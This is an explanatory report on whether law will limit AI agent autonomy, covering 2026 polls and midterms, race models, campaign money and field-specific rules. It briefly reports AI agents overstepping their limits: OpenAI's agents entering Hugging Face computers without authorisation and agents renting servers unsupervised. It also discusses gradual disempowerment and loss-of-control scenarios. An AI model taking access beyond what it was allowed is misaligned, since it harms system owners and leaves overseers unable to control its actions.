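Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

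This caution predates the incidents of summer 2026. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. By May 2026, 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

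Support for a pause or a ban depends heavily on the question asked. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The same month, Politico found that only 48% supported pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% supported continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

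The two polls are compatible. Data for Progress asked a single yes-or-no question about a package, so it is unclear how many of the 68% wanted the pause, the ban or both. Politico's figures compare support for pausing with support for continuing, and about a fifth of people chose neither. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a separate October study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, so a ban has considerable support even without the pause.

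Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They wanted to slow AI development without falling behind China. A politician could use this poll to argue for or against a strict law.

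How much people care also matters. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people online and found that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Politicians have little reason to pass a ban if the voters who support it choose candidates on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### The November 2026 midterms

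The 2026 midterm elections were the first large test of whether AI, as an issue, affects how people vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

The mandate rests largely on an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Reports differ on what the issue was. Lau and colleagues describe it as AI and data centres together, as does Walters, while *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, gives the same percentages for data centres alone. Either way, the 56% would include anyone who was worried about data centres but not about self-directed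 machines. Nazzaro and Frazin add that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns for voters.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. The count is slightly inflated because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

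People's reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked 1,000 adults in August about data centres in their communities, and 65% were opposed. When asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, including noise, and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Electricity bills had been an issue for at least a year. Associated Press' *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) described them as a key issue in that autumn's elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia.

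The electoral reward also looks larger for data centres than for AI in general. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. A few weeks earlier, AP-NORC had found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, and the two samples differ, but the contrast fits how candidates campaigned. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), they talked about lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

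Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 to make Texas the centre of AI development. As the backlash grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and beat him. Voters had other reasons to reject Abbott, but the race suggests that an unenforced limit can become a political liability if an opponent notices.

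### Were voters really voting about AI?

People who expect strict law can reply that voters had no chance to vote on agents, and that data centres are one of the few visible parts of the AI industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as their anger about energy prices. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) give this some support. People who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

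That connection is real, but it doesn't show which came first. Someone who first dislikes a data centre's noise and water use may come to dislike AI as well. Even a voter who opposes a data centre out of fear of AI might be worried about jobs, and a law to protect jobs could still let agents act without approval in every other respect.

The best direct evidence about autonomy comes from AP-NORC's September poll, in which about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is much closer to a demand for limits on self-direction than any vote on a data centre, and the pollsters asked about the environment and jobs separately.

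But the poll question about "human control" did not mention having to approve an agent's actions one by one or pay more for a slower service, so people could agree without weighing those drawbacks. IBTimes UK cautions that the results don't show which regulations people would support. The finance manager could tell a pollster that AI must stay under human control and still buy the agent that rents servers unsupervised, because it lowers the bill. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

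Fear can also make people give up on rules. The Contrarian article describes research by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about public issues, finding that both utopian and apocalyptic talk make AI seem unstoppable. People who believe this may see no point in regulating it. A Czech survey of 512 adults fits this pattern, but only loosely. Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* reports that 31% expected AI to escape human control and act against people, while 15% expected its development to stop or face sharp limits. The survey did not cover what people wanted to happen.

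The forecasters' best answer is that opinion changes when a danger stops being theoretical. The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. One of its contributors compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. If AI follows that pattern, an accident that voters could blame on a machine acting alone would lead them to demand a stricter law than the 2026 polls suggest.

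## The case that competition will keep limits weak

Even frightened voters may not get strict laws if every limit puts someone at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that makes its agents wait for approval may lose customers to a firm that doesn't, and a country that requires all its firms to do this may fall behind one that doesn't. People who accept this argument expect companies and governments to block binding limits, weaken them, or abandon them once a rival pulls ahead.

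### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this worry with a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

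Suppose a stronger team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and so scores 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 cuts its safety level to 0.3 and scores 0.4. The weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%, when it would have been 40% if the stronger team had won.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This may be because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

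The model fits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can go faster by relaxing precautions, as the reference article *AI race* points out. It is less clear that the model fits today's agents. OpenAI had an early lead with ChatGPT, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as the company now winning, so Anthropic evidently survived being behind for a while. Armstrong and colleagues drew practical lessons only on the condition that their results held up in more realistic models. Their model also leaves out government, and a commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum post about the paper, suggested adding a regulator.

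### Two firms, with and without a law

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows what a regulator could change. Two firms, Alder and Birch, sell agents that manage computing bills, in a market worth $12 million a year. Each firm decides whether its agent must ask a person before opening an account or may work unattended.

If both firms make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one agent works unattended, customers prefer it because it saves them time, so its maker takes $10 million and the other firm $2 million. But unattended agents have accidents, and news of them puts people off both products. Each unattended agent on the market therefore costs each firm $1 million a year. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars.

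| | Birch's agent asks | Birch's agent works unattended |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent asks** | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder 1, Birch 9 |
| **Alder's agent works unattended** | Alder 9, Birch 1 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

If Birch's agent asks, Alder earns 9 by letting its own agent work unattended and 6 by making it ask. If Birch's agent works unattended, Alder earns 4 by doing the same and 1 by making its agent ask. Alder does better with the unattended agent in both cases, and so does Birch. They end up with 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both agents asked.

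Suppose a law fines any firm $10 million for selling an unattended agent, and inspectors catch half of the offenders, so the expected fine is $5 million. If Birch obeys the law, Alder would earn $4 million (9 − 5) by breaking it and $6 million by obeying. If Birch breaks the law, Alder would lose $1 million (4 − 5) by breaking it too and earn $1 million by obeying. Alder does better by obeying in either case, and so does Birch, so both obey and earn $6 million each.

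The law works only if the expected fine is above 3. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected fine is 2, so Alder gains by breaking the law whatever Birch does.

Competition can therefore give firms a reason to ask for a law. Neither firm will hold back alone, but a law that binds both would raise each firm's profit by $2 million.

This depends on who suffers from the accidents. If an unattended agent cost its own maker more than $4 million a year, each firm would make its agent ask without any law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to shift more of the costs to developers. MeriTalk reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers knew, or had reason to know, of the agents' hacking abilities and failed to take reasonable safeguards. But if accidents hurt only outsiders, Alder and Birch would earn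 6 each with unattended agents too. They would gain nothing from the law and would probably oppose it if compliance cost them anything.

### A rival outside the law

Suppose Alder instead competes with Cedar, a foreign firm that the law can't reach. Alder's agent must ask for approval while Cedar's works unattended, so Alder earns 1 and Cedar earns 9. Without the law, each would earn 4. Alder would lobby against the rule it would have welcomed when its rival was Birch, and customers at home would mostly be using unattended agents anyway. A legislature could partly solve this by regulating every agent sold in the country, wherever its maker is based. But Alder would still lose sales abroad, and no rule about sales applies to a foreign army or research laboratory.

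American officials make this argument about China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, as saying in September that AI companies could regulate themselves but that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". President Trump called the issue of AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI in December says he regards AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. His concern for the stock market would apply even if China had no AI industry.

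Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which would be far more burdensome than most of the limits under discussion. A rule that an agent must ask permission before opening an account would delay some purchases, but it would not stop anybody from training a better model. China also has its own rules, including security assessments and powers to suspend services. The argument is therefore strong against a unilateral halt to frontier development and much weaker against rules on how businesses use agents. This distinction may not matter much politically, because a president who believes any new restriction helps China will oppose the mild ones too.

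Even some developers who want regulation accept part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would rather help the United States keep its lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to remote data centres, which would let American companies be more careful. This fits the race model, in which a team that is far ahead can take more precautions. But such measures could also increase enmity, which makes disaster more likely in the same model.

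### When companies and governments depend on machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose control of their economies and governments without a sudden AI takeover, because organisations that hand decisions to machines would outcompete those that don't. A company that kept strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage, and a state that relied on people for defence or economic development could fall behind one that gave AI more power.

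Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process also weakens the institutions that would have to pass a law if voters demanded one. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Governments also listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and work. If most revenue came from AI profits, a government would have less reason to listen. California's budget depends on AI fortunes, but for now those fortunes belong to people who can vote.

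A legislature might still require human oversight of critical decisions or limit autonomy in particular fields. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to hold up poorly. Every limit gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit. A firm would probably comply if approving an agent's purchases took the finance manager five minutes a day, but if it cost a fifth of the firm's revenue, somebody would look for a way to approve them in bulk. The limits would also work much less well if only some countries adopted them, because the people in the most powerful economies might then have the least control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI's influence will mostly be "stopgaps", though possibly important ones.

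This argument relies on incentives but doesn't establish how strong they are compared with fear, habit or elections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A strict legal limit could interrupt that progress, so anyone who uses these scenarios to predict weak law has partly assumed the answer. Competition between countries doesn't always loosen rules either. American nuclear regulation kept tightening even though other countries went on building plants.

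### Campaign money in 2026

Companies and investors who wanted lighter rules spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, but so did people who wanted stricter ones. Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, did most of the spending. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
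|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. Its message also relied on the race with China. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that an early advertisement for a Texas Republican referred to American technology investment in the race to beat China but did not mention AI directly.

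The most famous contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. It is hard to say how much the money mattered, since the better-funded side lost, but other politicians could easily read his defeat as a warning.

The victory also came with a setback when OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The Intercept analysed election records and found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's summary, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

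In the general election, ties to the industry looked more like a handicap. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who were behind major AI laws in California and Colorado. Even winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

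The industry can keep federal law weak without winning most elections, however. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans even if they all agree, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Lobbying on particular bills

The industry has had less success when it has openly fought individual state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May the association asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it.

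Companies have also sought pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Using the association's own assumptions, its chief economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

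The latest attempt to limit state AI laws is moving away from what the industry wanted. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for AI developers. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

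These defeats count against the claim that companies can block any limit they dislike. They are weaker evidence that strict limits are coming, because Congress has so far declined to weaken state law but has not passed a federal limit.

### Developers who ask for limits

Leading developers are asking for limits, so competition does not simply make companies oppose them. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that several developers spoke out again on 30 November. In their column, as reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei says the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

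Alder and Birch would behave in much the same way. Anthropic's conduct shows the difference between acting alone and acting under a common rule. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. A company that feared no competitor could adopt the longer wait now, without a law.

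Not all of the developers are asking for law. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they would rely on agreement between laboratories and give governments no specific role. Brockman had also given $25 million to Leading the Future earlier in the year. Someone who wants uniform standards and dislikes state laws could consistently call for limits and make that donation, but calling for limits is not the same as supporting the bills before Congress. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

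OpenAI's case for common standards also qualifies the race model's finding that teams become less careful when they know more about their rivals. Altman and Brockman argue that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are slowing down too. The two claims are compatible because the model contains no agreement, so teams use what they learn about rivals to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Under an agreement, they could use the same information to check whether the others are keeping their word.

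Amodei also believes that competition can make companies safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The evidence is his own account, though the revolt at OpenAI over Brockman's donations suggests that employees can put real pressure on a company. He concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for a company that is already ahead.

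Critics suspect the developers' motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. He may be right about the costs even if Amodei is sincere. Compliance costs of $1 million a year could close a start-up but would barely affect a company worth billions.

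At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Hawley answered "no, no, no" to proposals that he said would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and let them help write their own regulations. Two weeks earlier, in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards.

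Hawley's objection is a good reason to distrust a standard that the laboratories agree on among themselves, since they could choose one that suits their own products or keeps out competitors. The objection doesn't apply to binding law, which Hawley also wants. In the example, Alder and Birch need a rule that applies to both and a fine large enough to matter, but they don't have to write the rule themselves.

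## The case that law will limit autonomy field by field

Alarm and competition both affect whether a legislature will pass one large law on AI, but some scholars think the laws for particular fields matter more. Dangerous fields such as medicine, finance and transport already have their own rules and regulators, and most of those rules apply whether a person or a machine does the work. On this view, a general limit on autonomy is unlikely and unnecessary.

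### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI even as it becomes far more advanced.

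Supporters of this view point to a gap between what a model can do and what people dare use it for. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from what doctors already knew. Mistakes like this make hospitals and regulators slow to hand over serious decisions.

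Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from competition. Companies have often raced to cut safety, for instance in American steamboats, meatpacking and mining, because other people bore the cost of accidents. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost, much as a large enough fine changed what Alder and Birch did. They also see little reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, since most of the accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations. This reasoning doesn't cover armies, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI.

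They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Under least privilege, the computing-bill agent would have had no payment card. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person may approve requests without checking them and a slower product may lose to a less safe one.

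The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues against "extraordinary" interventions. It considers an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that didn't directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 seems to fit all three descriptions, while most traffic and banking law fits none.

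They also admit that the United States is bad at normal policymaking. Their approach needs Congress to legislate and fund programmes, and many agencies to work together, but veto points accumulated over decades make all of this hard. An order from the president is much quicker. The case for leaving AI to ordinary regulators is weaker if those regulators are short of money and staff.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants modest law, but because it distrusts government power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules, but any bill must survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance to pass a narrow law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The law would set a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, limit the executive's powers, and require the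 government to argue for a shutdown before a judge.

Londono would accept a general federal rule about dangerous AI if officials could rarely use it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably identify such risks before a system is in use. They would therefore have trouble setting the threshold for using the rule. They do not oppose all regulation, however. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

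### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, is the oldest of the main rules on automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still put their side of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The organisation that controls the data is responsible for breaches of these rules and can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

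The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that the article did not apply to it because it only calculated scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws heavily on it.

Article 22 covers systems like the recruitment agent that rejects applicants without a person's approval, and it already applies, unlike the AI Act's stop-button requirement. But its exceptions may still allow the agent's use. Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities accepts that a firm with tens of thousands of applicants may need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist, so the agent becomes easier to justify as the number of people it rejects grows.

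Some American states have gone further in individual fields. In 2026 California banned employers from firing workers by AI alone, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated management. Employers may still let an AI system compile the case for dismissal if a person makes the decision. Texas is stricter about health insurance. Since September 2025 it has barred the reviewers who judge whether a treatment is medically necessary from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". They may use AI for administration and fraud detection, and the state's insurance commissioner can inspect how they use it.

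The Texas rule restricts a machine's refusals of treatment but not its approvals. A wrong refusal may harm the patient's health, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money. This limit is more precise than anything in the general AI statutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a drawback of rules about decisions made "solely" by machines. If the law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, a firm gets no credit for auditing its system every month and passing doubtful cases to staff. The cheapest way to comply may be to hire somebody to click "reject", which protects applicants only if that person catches errors. The UK has moved away from this approach with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. The Act keeps tighter restrictions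 for sensitive data, such as health records.

### Trading by algorithm

Financial markets have the longest experience of machines that act faster than people can approve their actions. On 6 May 2010 an American fund company set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators that September, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose own programs hold contracts only briefly, bought the futures and rapidly resold them to one another. Their trading pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

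The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points and recovered most of the fall in one afternoon. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. An automatic cut-out at the exchange ended the slide in futures by stopping trading for five seconds, and prices steadied once trading resumed. Prosecutors later blamed part of the day's turmoil on a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, so the selling program was probably not the only cause.

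*AI as Normal Technology* uses this "Flash Crash" to show that regulators can act when automation becomes dangerous in a new area. Within weeks, American exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule. It forbids brokers to let clients' programs send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, as some had done. The broker must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a set credit limit or look like mistakes, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC had proposed the rule in January, before the crash, so the crash was not the only reason for it.

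The broker is responsible for failures even when it is also the victim. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year, in its first case under the rule. The fine was small next to the loss, which suggests that brokers already had a strong reason to avoid such accidents, though Knight Capital still failed to avoid one.

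The EU's rules come closer to limiting self-direction. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to notify their regulator that they do so, test their programs, set trading limits and keep a "kill" function that can cancel every outstanding order at once. No general AI law in force in late 2026 requires such a built-in stop. The kill function works partly because a cancelled order, unlike a rented server, costs nothing further.

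The American and European rules both let a machine make trades without a person approving each one, as long as it stays within limits that people set beforehand.

### Driverless vehicles

Road law started from the opposite position, because it assumed a human driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European states, requires every moving vehicle to have one. This was in effect a human-decision rule for the roads, although nobody wrote it with computers in mind.

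States have since loosened the requirement for a driver. A 2020 United Nations regulation set conditions under which a car may keep its lane on a motorway without the driver watching, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. An amendment to the Vienna Convention, in effect since 2022, treats the requirement as met when a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical and national rules. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles on approved routes, provided a human supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and, when it gets stuck, approve the manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor's role resembles the approver's on the five-level scale of agent autonomy.

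The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 most clearly assigns responsibility for how a machine behaves. A vehicle may drive itself only if the government has authorised it as meeting the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. While it drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and responsibility passes to the company that obtained the authorisation, which knows most about how the system makes decisions.

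California can stop a company from running driverless cars by suspending its permits. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and saying the company had misrepresented its technology's safety. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

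Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and conclude that safety and commercial success went together. Waymo was the most careful and became the leader, Cruise and Uber gave up, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators. They believe the connection was causal, and that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its permit. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which they call aggressive, is still in the business. But Cruise's case shows that a state can stop a fleet of self-directed machines without a general AI law. California could do so because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

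### Agents that buy, promise and break in

Software agents have no equivalent of the vehicle code, so courts apply the general law of contract, agency and computer misuse. In the United States, the starting point favors automation. The federal ESIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract is not void merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The finance manager's firm would therefore struggle to escape its server contracts by arguing that no human had agreed to them.

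After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. As Blycha and colleagues note, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline had to pay the customer about C$800. The same year, in *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software to screen job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide who would win, but its ruling means that the vendor of a recruitment agent may be liable, alongside the employer, for the agent's rejections.

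Computer-misuse law raises the separate question of whether an agent may access everything its user may access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's access. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction and found that Comet probably entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the injunction on hold. If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, any website could shut out agents by refusing them permission, and the manager's agent might break the law just by signing in to a cloud provider that had forbidden it. Private companies would then set many of the limits on what agents may do, and courts would enforce them.

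The break-in at Hugging Face is a much harder case for this body of law. American and British hacking offences depend on what someone knew or intended. OpenAI's agents got into computers they had no right to enter, but prosecutors would have trouble showing that any person meant them to. California has therefore brought a civil case instead. Blycha and colleagues report that in *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether existing law covers the alleged conduct.

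The words people use for such events may affect who pays. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling agents "rogue" draws investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from management's decisions about how to design and run the test. Investigators who accept this language may end up making the company's defence for it. Air Canada's argument failed in a case about one chatbot that misquoted a fare policy, but it could sound more persuasive in a case about hundreds of agents that nobody could follow in real time.

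Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offer what they call a middle ground between the security experts and the AI safety community. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want policy to make this clear. That would be unnecessary if existing law were already clear, so even the leading defenders of ordinary law think it needs some repair.

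### Permission with conditions

In most of these fields, the law allows machines to act alone under certain conditions. Trading programs need limits and a kill function, driverless taxis need permits, and purchasing agents need someone who is bound by their contracts. The Texas and California rules that reserve certain decisions for people are exceptions.

Legal permission has sometimes increased the use of machines. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of small drones, whose legal status in the United States was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Businesses that had been afraid of breaking the law now knew what it allowed. The change to the Vienna Convention likewise removed a legal obstacle to driverless cars.

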